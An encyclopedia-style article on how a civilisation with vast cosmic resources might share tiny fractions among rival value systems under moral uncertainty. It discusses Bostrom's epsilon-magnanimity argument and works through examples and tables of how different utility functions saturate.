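# Bargaining over tiny fractions of vast resources under moral uncertainty

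## Vast resources, rival values and moral uncertainty

Bargaining over tiny fractions of vast resources is a topic in moral philosophy and bargaining theory about how a civilisation with an enormous stock of matter and energy should divide it among value systems that disagree. A value system here means any set of views or preferences about which outcomes are better, whether it belongs to a person, a group or a moral theory. The central claim is that a tiny share each could almost fully satisfy many value systems, with almost no loss to the rest. If the claim is right, it bears on what groups with different values could agree to and on what a person should do when they don't know which moral theory is correct.

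Suppose that a future civilisation can reach 10^20 stars and that two groups have a claim on them. The Earth party wants Earth's people and wildlife to flourish, and cares about nothing further away. The happiness party wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, and would use every star to produce it, including the Sun. If they compete for control with even chances of winning, the Earth party runs a 50% risk of losing all it cares about, and the happiness party runs a 50% risk that the stars stay empty. If they instead agree to leave the Sun and its planets to the Earth party and everything else to the happiness party, the Earth party is certain to get all it wanted. The happiness party gives up one star in 10^20, and its expected share rises from half of the stars to almost all of them. Even if the Earth party also asks for a reserve of a million stars for when the Sun burns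 out, its share is only one part in 10^14.

The example is favourable because the parties want different but not opposite things, one of them is content with very little, neither can be sure of winning, and both keep their word. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from cases where one of these conditions fails.

### How large the accessible resources are

The accessible resources, often called the cosmic endowment, are all the matter and energy that a civilisation could ever reach and use. Reasoning from their size goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement. Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, which he estimated to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star sustained ten billion people on average, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at once. The number is far higher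 if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumed that the resources of each star could support 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain requires 10^17 per second. He concluded that every century of delay loses the potential for about 10^38 lives.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should care much more about whether settlement ever happens than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper treated the reachable stars as a stock of a certain size, which naturally raises the question of how to divide it, though Bostrom's argument does not concern sharing.

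Later estimates cover a much larger region. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), a paper on how the arrival of AI far beyond human ability should change policy, estimates that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are reachable. These could support roughly 10^35 biological human lives or 10^58 digital minds, according to the paper. The three figures depend on different assumptions.

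The star count assumes that no other civilisation has got there first and that the probes are self-copying, meaning that they land in a distant galaxy, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. The range draws on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far such probes could travel before the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. Probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies. At 80% of light speed the number is 762 million, and at 99% it is 4.13 billion. Launching them would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, if the self-copying part weighs only 30 grams and the planet Mercury has already been dismantled to build solar collectors. Nobody has built any of this, but the paper considers only designs that known physics allows.

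The distance light can travel sets an upper limit on the resources a civilisation could reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, finds that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The reachable volume grows with the cube of travel speed, so a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Delay matters much less, since a civilisation that spent a million years deciding how to divide the galaxies would lose only about 0.02% of them.

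The figure for biological lives is a multiplication, which Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, sets out. One star in ten has a planet that people could live on, or could make fit to live on. Each such planet then carries a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century, so that there are ten million lifetimes one after another. Starting from the top of the range of stars, this gives

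10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^7 lifetimes = 10^35 lives.

The digital figure is based on computers rather than planets. Solar collectors surround each star and capture most of its energy, which powers computers running close to the physical limits of efficiency. The lives are those of emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains. Bostrom estimates that the computers could perform at least 10^85 operations over the lifetime of the stars, enough for 10^58 lives of a hundred years at about 10^27 operations each. The estimate assumes that an emulation has experiences and that its life counts as a human life does. The argument for small shares needs only the count of stars, so a reader who doubts these assumptions can ignore the 10^58 figure.

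Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that both of Bostrom's totals count lives that could exist, not lives to expect, and that his assumptions are very cautious. One of them, a billion people per star system, is lower than almost any estimate of how many people the Earth alone can support. Newberry's own totals, for a civilisation that settles other galaxies and lasts until new stars stop forming, are 10^45 to 10^46 biological lives and about 10^54 digital ones. The biological total is at least ten billion times Bostrom's, while the digital total is ten thousand times smaller than his, so none of these totals deserves much trust as a prediction.

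Sharing depends on the ratio between what a value system needs and what is available, which can be tiny even if the total is greatly overestimated. By Ord's figures, the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, the Sun emits 4 × 10^26 watts, and all the stars in the region that light could reach emit 4 × 10^46 watts. Reserving all of the Earth's sunlight would take five parts in 10^30 of the total, and reserving the whole Sun would take one part in 10^20. If the true total were a million times smaller, the Sun's share would still be only one part in 10^14.

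Two of the assumptions could fail in ways that are harder to quantify. The first is that there are no other civilisations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) presents a model in which some civilisations expand fast and fill the universe early. On that model, humanity appeared when it did because a later arrival would have found no empty space, and its resources would end where a neighbour's territory began. The second assumption, on which Ord's limits rely, is that dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space accelerate, is constant. Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?* (2025) reports signs that it may have been weakening over the last few billion years, based on a telescope survey that covered six million galaxies in its first year. Ord expects roughly similar limits for as long as the expansion keeps accelerating.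 If the acceleration stopped for good, more galaxies would come within reach, and any fixed need would take up an even smaller share of the total.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

The Earth party and the happiness party are two groups who disagree, but one person alone can face a very similar problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether buying the meal is permissible. This is moral uncertainty. A person's credence in a moral theory is the probability they assign to it.

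In another case, a single planner controls all 10^20 stars. The planner gives 60% credence to a theory on which only total happiness matters and 40% to one on which only a flourishing Earth matters. The planner has nobody to negotiate with, but still has to decide whether to spare the Sun.

The two settings share most of their mathematics. In both there is a list of value systems. Write x for the fraction of the resources that one of them receives, u(x) for how well things go by its standards with that fraction, and w for the weight it carries. The task is to choose fractions that add up to no more than 1, by some rule that takes account of every u and every w. Among parties, the weight might stand for bargaining power or for what each of them owns. For a single agent it stands for credence. (This simple form leaves out value systems that also care about what the others do with their shares.)

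However, the reasons for sharing differ between the two settings. When two parties divide the stars, each gets something it wants. When one planner divides the stars between two theories and only one is correct, some of the resources go to a purpose that matters less than the planner thought it might, or not at all. The planner accepts this loss as a kind of insurance against being wrong. Theories also can't refuse offers, bluff, make threats or break promises as real parties can, so any bargain between them is imagined. In the model known as the moral parliament, for example, delegates negotiate on behalf of each theory. An argument that works in one setting may therefore need separate support in the other. The two settings can also occur together, since people bargaining over resources may be unsure what is right.

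### Terms used in both settings

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a value system ranks higher. In the example, the Earth party's utility is 1 if the Earth flourishes and 0 if not, and the happiness party's utility is the fraction of the stars that it can use. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, because an even chance of 1 or 0 counts as being as good as a certain 0.5. The contest for control is therefore worth 0.5 to each party.

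A value system has diminishing returns if each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the unit before. Bostrom and colleagues think that typical people have diminishing returns in power as well as wealth. Most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. The Earth party is an extreme case, since the Sun gives it everything it wants and so a second star adds nothing. The happiness party has no diminishing returns, because it always values twice as many stars twice as much.

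A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for at least one party and worse for none. Replacing the contest with the agreement is a Pareto improvement because it moves the Earth party from 0.5 to 1 and the happiness party from 0.5 to just under 1. Whether a proposal qualifies depends on the starting point. Bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point, which is what each party gets, or what the theorist assumes each gets, if they reach no bargain. Here it is 0.5 for both. If the happiness party had already controlled every star, the disagreement point would have been 0 for the Earth party and 1 for the happiness party. The happiness party would then lose one part in 10^20 by sparing the Sun and gain nothing, so the Earth party would have to rely on its generosity, though only a little would be needed. Bostrom and colleagues use the name epsilon-magnanimity for a future in which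 many values each receive the minute share they need.

Two decision rules from the book by MacAskill and colleagues serve as reference points for the lone planner. Under the simpler one, "my favourite theory", the planner chooses an option permitted by the theory in which they have the highest credence. The planner with 60% credence in the happiness theory would use every star for happiness, including the Sun.

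The other rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. An agent following MEC averages these values across theories, weighting each by its credence, and chooses the option with the highest average. If the numbers from the example measure choiceworthiness on a common scale, using every star for happiness scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Sparing the Sun scores 0.6 × (1 − 10^-20) + 0.4 × 1, which is almost exactly 1, so a planner who follows MEC spares the Sun.

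## The argument that every value can have a small share

The agreement between the Earth party and the happiness party illustrates a more general argument, which Bostrom and colleagues make in a short passage on the "cornucopia" that superintelligent AI might bring. They imagine economic growth so large that a small fraction of yearly output would be enough to largely realise many of the things people value. The argument does not depend on where the wealth comes from.

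Without defending a particular moral theory, Bostrom and colleagues ask how unusual circumstances should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are to begin with. For example, people who care a lot about economic equality and people who care little about it might both have reason to give it more weight when circumstances change, though they would still disagree about how much. Bostrom and colleagues similarly conclude that great wealth makes it more important for weakly supported values to receive something, however generous a person thinks a society should be today.

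### The steps of the argument

Bostrom and colleagues write in ordinary prose, but their reasoning breaks down into five premises and a conclusion:

1. The resources of a future civilisation may be so large that a minute fraction of them would exceed everything people have today.
2. Some values are resource-satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources realises them almost fully and more adds almost nothing.
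3. Some resource-satiable values have a little support and no direct opposition, and compete with more strongly supported values only for resources.
4. A minute fraction of the resources would therefore almost fully realise each of these values, and the stronger values would lose almost nothing.
5. If a value has some support and realising it costs the others almost nothing, a future that realises it is better than one that does not.
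6. It is therefore desirable that every such value gets at least the small share it needs.

The last line describes epsilon-magnanimity. Mathematicians use epsilon for an arbitrarily small positive quantity, so the name means a very small amount of generosity.

Step 4 also requires that the list of values not be too long, given the share each one needs. If each value needed one star out of 10^20, a billion values would take only one part in 10^11 of the total. But a thousand values that each needed 0.1% would take everything.

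Step 3 excludes many values. The happiness party's value is not resource-satiable, so no small share will come close to realising it. A value with no support has nobody to ask for a share on its behalf. Direct opposition means that some people would object to a value even if it used none of their resources. For example, a group that wanted to stage fights to the death would need only one arena, but most people would still want to stop it. Some values also compete for a particular thing rather than for resources in general. If two religions each want sole possession of the same hill, they can't both have it, however many galaxies are available.

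In their argument, Bostrom and colleagues require "no direct opposition" to a value, but their closing recommendations include values that people have little objection to apart from the resources they would use. The looser condition is easier to defend, since among billions of people somebody objects to almost anything. But it doesn't specify how much opposition is too much, which is harder to decide when opponents can make threats.

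They expect the qualifying values to include basic welfare and a guaranteed income for every human, community goods, ethical ideals, and artistic or sentimental projects. They also think helping animals, including wild ones, would be feasible and desirable.

### Three examples

Suppose the world economy grows until 5% of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would take about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. Paying everyone that income then would have taken two to four times everything the world produced.

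Output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once brain emulations achieve human-level machine intelligence. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years. Each further doubling halves the percentage needed. After about 25 doublings, the same income would cost 0.00001% of world output, the figure given in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the argument.

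Bostrom and colleagues think the case for this policy would be stronger than today's case for a basic income, because a basic income now would pay much less, take a larger percentage of output and risk drastically reducing the supply of labour. They add that 5% is only half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give to philanthropy.

The calculation keeps the population at its 2018 level, but a guaranteed income for everyone is resource-satiable only if something limits the number of people. If the population grew as fast as the economy, output per person would stay the same, and the income would always take up the same share of output. The problem is most acute if digital minds count as people, because software is easy to copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that fast-multiplying digital minds with an equal claim to a basic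 income could quickly exhaust the money available for it. As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough wealth to support it.

The next example is about foreign aid. Imagine a world of widespread poverty, with one state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. It then matters enormously that the state gives 0.1% rather than nothing. For a poor state the same choice hardly matters, because 0.1% of its output wouldn't achieve much. In the most extreme case, it might not make much difference whether the rich state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

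The table shows what percentage of the need each level of giving would cover, for three states of different wealth. It assumes that every dollar of aid does the same amount of good until the need is fully met.

| State's yearly output | Gives 0% | Gives 0.1% | Gives 1% | Gives 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the total need | 0% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ten times the total need | 0% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
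| A thousand times the total need | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The remaining example is a social planner who cares mostly about what human consumers want and only a little about animal welfare. While the society is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the society grows richer, the planner eventually brings in laws to discourage factory farming. A planner who cared more about animals would do so sooner, and one who didn't care about them never would.

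Bostrom and colleagues give no figures here, but a simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose that ending factory farming adds $500 a year to each person's food bill, and that people mind this in proportion to the share of their income it takes. A planner who thinks the benefit to animals is worth 1% of people's incomes will end factory farming when the average income reaches $50,000. A planner who cares a thousand times less will do so when it reaches $50 million, about ten doublings later. A planner with no concern for animals will not do so at any income.

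The model works because the consumers have diminishing returns too. Five hundred dollars matters less to them as they grow richer, so the planner's weak concern eventually outweighs it. If the planner valued every dollar of consumption equally, however rich people were, a concern too weak to justify the law at $50,000 would still be too weak at $50 million. The happiness party likewise values every star equally, however many it has.

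Bostrom and colleagues also note that technology, such as bioengineered meat, might remove the conflict. If the substitute were as good and as cheap as ordinary meat, the planner would not need to be generous.

### From more generosity to some generosity

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the priority today may be to make people more altruistic, whereas in a cornucopia it would be to minimize the chance of there being no altruism at all.

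The two aims can favour different policies. Suppose one policy guarantees that those who control the resources will give away 0.1% of them, while another creates an even chance that they will give away 10% or nothing. The second policy gives away 5% on average, so on average it does fifty times as much as the first for a cause that needs 10% of all resources. But a cause that needs only 0.1% is certain to get enough under the first policy and has a 50% chance of getting nothing under the second.

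Barely positive generosity would not be enough. A gift of 0.0001% would cover only a thousandth of a need for 0.1%, and Bostrom and colleagues want a guaranteed floor significantly above zero. They would also welcome more than the floor. The change of aim makes sense only for resource-satiable values. For the happiness party, the average still matters as much as before.

### Reasons to give the shares

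Even if granting the shares means giving up very little, someone needs a reason to grant them, so the argument needs step 5. Bostrom and colleagues find it intuitive that a future with epsilon-magnanimity is better than one without, and offer three possible grounds for this intuition.

One reason to favor a future in which every value has a small share is that many people alive today would prefer it, especially those whose modest wants go unmet while resources are scarce. This assumes that their preferences should count, or at least that they have enough influence for others to take notice. The reason is strongest while nobody knows who will end up in control, since an actor who has already won has no need to insure against losing. Bostrom and colleagues observe that nobody is sure when, where or by whom advanced AI will be created, so most actors would benefit from a kind of insurance in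 which the winners share their gains.

Another reason is normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what people ought to do and includes moral uncertainty. The most powerful actors may think there is some chance that a resource-satiable value is correct, and they could satisfy it with a trivial share of their resources. A moral parliament, or another method of handling the uncertainty, may then favour doing so. This assumes that these actors have doubts, want to do what is right, and use a method that gives some weight to theories they think less likely. The last assumption fails for the planner who follows "my favourite theory", who has doubts but still uses every star for happiness.

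Methods that do give weight to unlikely theories can also lead to different conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom consider an agent who could use resources either for existing humans or to create "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would gain far more wellbeing from the same resources. They write that, depending on the method, the agent might conclude that everything should go to super-beneficiaries, even if it thinks this is probably not the best use. Or it might set some resources aside for humans, even if it thinks super-beneficiaries should probably have them all. Shulman and Bostrom find the second result more plausible.

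One way to arrive at the first result is to count losses in absolute terms. If 10^20 stars could support 10^35 biological lives, then each star could support 10^15. Under a theory that adds up lives, sparing the Sun can therefore count as a loss of 10^15 lives, although the Sun is only one part in 10^20 of the total. Giving up a small share is "almost nothing" only if the agent measures the loss as a fraction of the total rather than as an amount.

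The remaining ground is charity. Some actors want to be generous or recognise a duty to be, so they have reason to make a special effort to bring about an epsilon-magnanimous future. Bostrom and colleagues extend this to actors who merely want "to not be a complete jerk". That is a very low standard, but it still assumes that the people in control have some charitable motive, and those who have none are the most likely to give nothing.

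Bostrom and colleagues also argue that everyone exposed to the risks of developing superintelligent AI deserves some of the benefits as compensation. On this argument, people have a claim to a share even if the powerful are neither morally uncertain nor kind. However, a value such as the protection of a landscape cannot be owed compensation, so the argument does not support giving it a share.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They estimate that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as desirable as the first. A 50-50 gamble between the first two policies would be worth only about half as much to each side as getting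 its own way. Shulman and Bostrom therefore favour making the third policy more likely and the other two less likely, whether as a hedge against moral error, out of respect for different moral views, or for strategic and political reasons.

The human share in this compromise is far larger than the Earth party's. Of 10^20 stars, 0.01% is 10^16, or more than a million for every person alive today. The 90% estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it does not depend on human wants levelling off anywhere near present standards of living.

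### Two routes to an epsilon-magnanimous future

Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways such a future could come about. Many actors with different values could each have some non-negligible influence on it, or at least one extremely powerful actor could be slightly generous.

If many actors have influence, none of them needs to be generous. The Earth party can look after the Earth with its own share. But every value then needs a supporter with some power, and the animals in the planner's example have no power of their own. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to distribute power widely: the gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power. People who would otherwise each pursue a personal project can agree to pool their resources for something they all value. This works only if people have some shared goals as well as personal ones.

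The other route depends on the motives of whoever ends up with the most power. Bostrom and colleagues think power is more likely to become extremely concentrated during a transition to superintelligent AI than in familiar circumstances, though they do not claim that this is likely. For example, the first developer might gain a decisive advantage, or automated surveillance might let a regime survive without public support.

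If there is a 10% chance that a single ruler cares nothing for anyone else's values, there is a 10% chance that all those values get nothing. If ten actors shared power and each independently had a 10% chance of being indifferent, the chance that all ten were indifferent would be one in ten billion. Real actors would be less independent, since people who rise to power in the same way may well have similar motives. A generous actor would also have to be strong enough to stop the other nine from taking back what it gave.

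### Is there plenty to go around?

Bostrom had made a related remark a few years earlier in *Superintelligence*. When discussing how to design a superintelligent AI, he wrote that the cosmic endowment is so large that "there is plenty to go around", even if the design wastes some of it or imposes limits that turn out to be unnecessary. He was arguing for tolerating waste rather than for sharing, but both depend on the idea that losing a small part of the endowment matters very little.

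Readers of the book have replied that this is true for only some plausible values. Even if each person has diminishing returns to resources, the total value may not. Suppose that a person's wellbeing stops rising once they have one unit of resources. A fixed population of a billion people then needs a billion units, and anything beyond that is surplus. But if the aim is to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, the best use of the surplus is to create more people with one unit each. Total value would then rise in proportion to resources, however many there were.

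Each person's returns from extra resources could also diminish more slowly in the future. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that diminishing returns should make it easier to agree on a fair division. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of that part of the book for an online reading group, he adds that this may be less true in the future. Rich people today can buy more entertainment than they have time to enjoy. If resources could buy extra time, people might keep finding uses for them long after they would now lose interest.

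Abundance alone therefore does not show that every value can have a small share. The values must also gain little or nothing from more resources once they have a tiny fraction of the total. Giving them their shares must take nothing from other people except the resources, and the fights to the death do not meet this condition. Finally, whoever controls the resources must have a reason to give some up, because an actor who wants every star also wants the Sun, however little difference one star makes.

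## How large a share different values need

Bostrom and colleagues first describe the values that a very rich civilisation could satisfy with a small share of its resources as having "diminishing returns in resources (over reasonable expenditure brackets)", and later use the stronger term "resource-satiable". Only the second description supports the argument for tiny shares. Even if a value's returns diminish so steeply that the first star contributes billions of times as much as the last, satisfying that value almost fully can still take most of the universe.

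### Four ways for value to grow

As before, x is the share of all accessible resources that a value receives, so x = 1 means everything. The saturation scale s is the share at which a value begins to level off. The examples below use s = 10^-10, only for illustration. That share is ten billion stars out of 10^20, or slightly more than one star for every person alive today.

The table compares four functions. Dividing each function by its value at x = 1 puts them on a common scale, where owning nothing scores 0% and owning everything scores 100%. Each of the last three columns gives the share needed to reach a particular score.

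| Value | Function | Share for 50% | Share for 90% | Share for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 1 − e^(−x/s) | 6.9 × 10^-11 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 4.6 × 10^-10 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + x/s) | 0.001% | 10% | 79% |
| Square root | √x | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Linear | x | 50% | 90% | 99% |

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a very good future, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a similar scale. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well scores 1. They call a future "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5 and "near-best" if above 0.9.

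Each additional s closes 63% of the remaining gap, so the saturating value scores 63% at s, 86% at 2s and 95% at 3s. It reaches 99% when e^(−x/s) falls to 0.01, at x = s × ln 100, or about 4.6s, which is 46 billion stars. About two billion such values could all reach 99% at the same time.

Once its share is well above s, the logarithmic value gains about ten percentage points each time the share grows tenfold, because the whole universe is 10^10 times s. A share of 0.001% scores 50%, a share of 0.1% scores 70%, and a share of 10% scores 90%. The last ten points require the remaining 90% of the stars. A score of 99% requires 10^9.9 times s, which is 79% of the stars. The 46 billion stars that almost fully satisfy the saturating value would give the logarithmic one a score of only 7.5%.

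Under the square-root value, the score is the square root of the share of resources, so doubling the score takes four times the resources. A quarter of the universe's resources gives a score of 50%, and a score of 99% takes about 98% of them (0.99 × 0.99). Under the linear value, the score equals the share.

### Steeply diminishing returns

The logarithmic and square-root values both have very steeply diminishing returns. The first of the 10^20 stars is worth ten billion times as much as the last for the logarithmic value, and twenty billion times as much for the square-root value. Each of the last 90% of the stars adds very little, but there are 9 × 10^19 of them, and together they provide 10% of the logarithmic value's score and 68% of the square-root value's.

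A more sharply curved function does not easily remove the problem. If value grows with the tenth root of resources, 0.1% of the universe is enough to score 50%, but scoring 99% still requires 90% of it. Reducing s in the logarithmic function also helps little. With s at 10^-20, so that returns begin to level off at a single star, scoring 99% still requires 63% of the universe. Lowering that share to 10% would require an s of about 10^-100, far less than one atom's share of the stars.

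MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside moral views on which value grows more slowly than resources but has no upper limit, because they find such views less plausible than those with a limit. The logarithmic and square-root functions are still useful for testing the premise, whether or not anyone holds a moral view with exactly that shape.

Diminishing returns do support a weaker conclusion, which is that sharing is better than fighting. Suppose that ten parties have different values of the same mathematical shape, and each has a 10% chance of winning everything. The contest is worth 10% to each of them. If they split the universe equally instead, each party scores 90% if its value is logarithmic and 32% if it is a square root. Linear parties score 10% either way. Logarithmic parties therefore have an excellent reason to share, but they are sharing tenths of the universe rather than billionths.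 (The division that a bargain would actually produce is a separate question.)

The same distinction matters for a deal described in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which one group turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards and another uses all the other galaxies to maximise total wellbeing. Forethought assumes that the first group's utopia achieves most of the value that group thinks possible. The Milky Way has roughly 200 billion stars (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, *A Map of the Universe*, 2005), or two parts in 10^9 of the total used here. That share gives the saturating value practically 100% of its maximum. It would give the logarithmic value 13% and the square-root value 0.004%, so a group with either of those values would give up most of what it cared about.

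*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay that proposes a similar division, estimates that everyday values such as raising children and enjoying weekends could be 99% satisfied near Earth. It calls these values scope-insensitive, meaning that they depend little on the scale of what happens. The estimate relies on that assumption, because diminishing returns alone would not be enough.

### When people stop spending

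A value can also appear satisfied because something else offers a better return. In Forethought's essay on moral public goods, people who spend x dollars on basic goods, such as food and shelter, get √x units of value from them. They can also buy simulations of themselves, which add 0.025 units of value per dollar without limit. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) units, which falls below 0.025 once x passes 400. Every further dollar goes to simulations, so even a dictator with $100 trillion would spend only $400 on basics.

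Forethought expects very rich people to "quickly saturate" preferences with diminishing returns. In the example, though, the dictator could gain far more from basics. Spending $400 on them yields 20 units of value, while spending the entire fortune would yield √10^14, or ten million, so basics score 0.0002% on the table's scale. The dictator spends so little on basics because the simulations are a better purchase, and would spend everything on basics if there were nothing else to buy.

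*Convergence and Compromise* argues that most resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, provided that people deliberately decide how to use those resources. If that is right, a square-root preference would receive a minute share alongside a linear one, but this would not be evidence that a minute share was enough to satisfy it.

### Larger needs and smaller universes

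A small share of the resources can satisfy the saturating value only if s is small. Since s is the ratio of the need to the available resources, it rises if the need is larger than expected or the resources are smaller. The next table holds the need fixed at a saturation scale of ten billion stars and reduces the number of stars available. The last column shows how close the value would get to its ceiling if it received all the available stars.

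| Stars available | Saturation scale s | Share for 99% of the possible score | Ceiling reached with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^-10 | 4.6 × 10^-10 | 100% |
| 10^12 | 0.01 | 4.6% | 100% |
| 2 × 10^11 | 0.05 | 23% | 100% |
| 10^11 | 0.1 | 46% | 99.995% |
| 10^10 | 1 | 98% | 63% |
| 10^9 | 10 | 99% | 9.5% |

As with the Sun's share, the share needed would stay small even if the number of stars were greatly overestimated. With a million times fewer stars, the value would still need less than 0.05% of them. Gott and colleagues estimate that radio signals from Earth could eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. If a civilisation could use them all, the share needed would be a twentieth of that in the first row.

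The third row roughly describes a civilisation confined to the Milky Way. Four values with this need could each reach 99%, but there would not be enough for a fifth. A civilisation could end up with this little by waiting too long to expand. According to Ord, the expansion of space will cut off the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies gravitationally bound to it from the rest of the universe in about 150 billion years. A civilisation that had not left by then could never reach anything beyond those galaxies.

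When resources are scarce, a satiable value can behave almost like a linear one. In the last two rows, the value still has a ceiling, but the available resources run out before the curve bends much. The poor state in the foreign-aid example is in the same position.

More resources shrink the share needed by some values but not by others. If the number of stars doubles, the saturating value needs half the share it did before. The logarithmic value's share falls much more slowly. The square-root and linear values could achieve more in a larger universe, but they need the same share however large it is.

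All these figures assume that whoever receives a share uses it as well as possible by the value's own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that larger amounts can make up for poor use if a value has a ceiling, but not if it is linear. At 1% efficiency, the saturating value in the first table needs a hundred times as much to reach 99%, which is still less than one part in ten million. Even with all the resources, the linear value scores only 1%, the square-root value 10% and the logarithmic value 80%.

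### Why a ceiling is not enough

A value is bounded if there is some fixed level of goodness that no possible world could exceed. The saturating function is bounded because it never rises above 1. The other three have no ceiling, and their 100% mark is the point at which the accessible resources run out. A bounded value must eventually have diminishing returns, but it saturates early only if a small share brings it close to its ceiling.

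A value with a ceiling can still need a large share of resources, because the ceiling may be very high. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a view with an extremely high bound is approximately linear in practice. A value that levelled off only after using a thousand times the accessible resources (s = 1,000) would need practically 99% of the universe to score 99%. A bargainer could not work out how much to offer just from knowing that such a value has a ceiling.

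A value may also start to level off early and then approach its ceiling very slowly. The function 1 − (1 + x/s)^(−0.1) is bounded, and its returns begin to fall at s = 10^-10, as the saturating value's do. With the whole universe, it reaches 90% of its ceiling. It needs only four parts in 10^8 of the universe to get half of that amount and 0.16% to get nine-tenths of it, but 42% to get 99% of it. A small s therefore doesn't guarantee that a tiny share will nearly satisfy a value, because that also depends on how quickly returns fall beyond s.

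MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the most natural kind of bounded view limits the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably much larger than the part humans could affect, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity would then add very little to an enormous total. Over such a small range, any smooth curve relating resources to value is almost straight, so twice the resources would do almost exactly twice the good.

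Suppose a value follows the bounded function x/(x + s), where x is the share of accessible resources devoted to it and s is 10^-10. If nothing of value exists elsewhere, about one part in 10^8 of those resources is enough to reach 99% of the maximum value. If other civilisations already use b times the accessible resources for equally good ends, the improvement humanity can make is proportional to x/(x + b + s), so b + s replaces s as the saturation scale. When b is 1,000, the share needed for 99% of the possible improvement rises from about one part in 10^8 to about 99%.

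The saturating function's scale, by contrast, stays the same whatever exists elsewhere, so a tiny share would still achieve 99% of what humanity could add. But that amount shrinks by a factor of e^(b/s), which would be e^(10 billion) even if b were only 1. The universe would already be so close to its maximum value that nothing humans did could make a noticeable difference.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result about populations. They study theories on which the value of a world is not just the sum of individual contributions. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing. If humanity were alone, creating more equally happy people would leave the average unchanged, so a small population could achieve as much as a large one. But if N people with average wellbeing m already exist elsewhere, adding n people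 with wellbeing w changes the average by n(w − m)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, this change is almost exactly proportional to n, so creating twice as many people does nearly twice as much good. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

A view can avoid the effect by limiting only the value of the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such views face major problems. For example, such a view can prefer one option to another even if the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value. The limit would also have to be low enough for humanity to approach it with the resources it can reach.

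## Whether real moral views and preferences level off

People can usually say what their values are about, and that often settles whether a minute share of resources would be enough. It could be enough for a value concerned with one family or one planet, but not for one concerned with happiness wherever it occurs, because every further galaxy could hold more happiness.

### Comfort, family and places

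Personal comfort levels off early, since a person can enjoy only so much food, space and travel in a lifetime of fixed length. Giving everyone alive a whole star would use a minute share of the available resources, and comfort requires far less than a star. This limit disappears if people want longer lives or more copies of themselves. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that a person could coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. These preferences are purely selfish, but they are as hard to satisfy as those of the happiness party.

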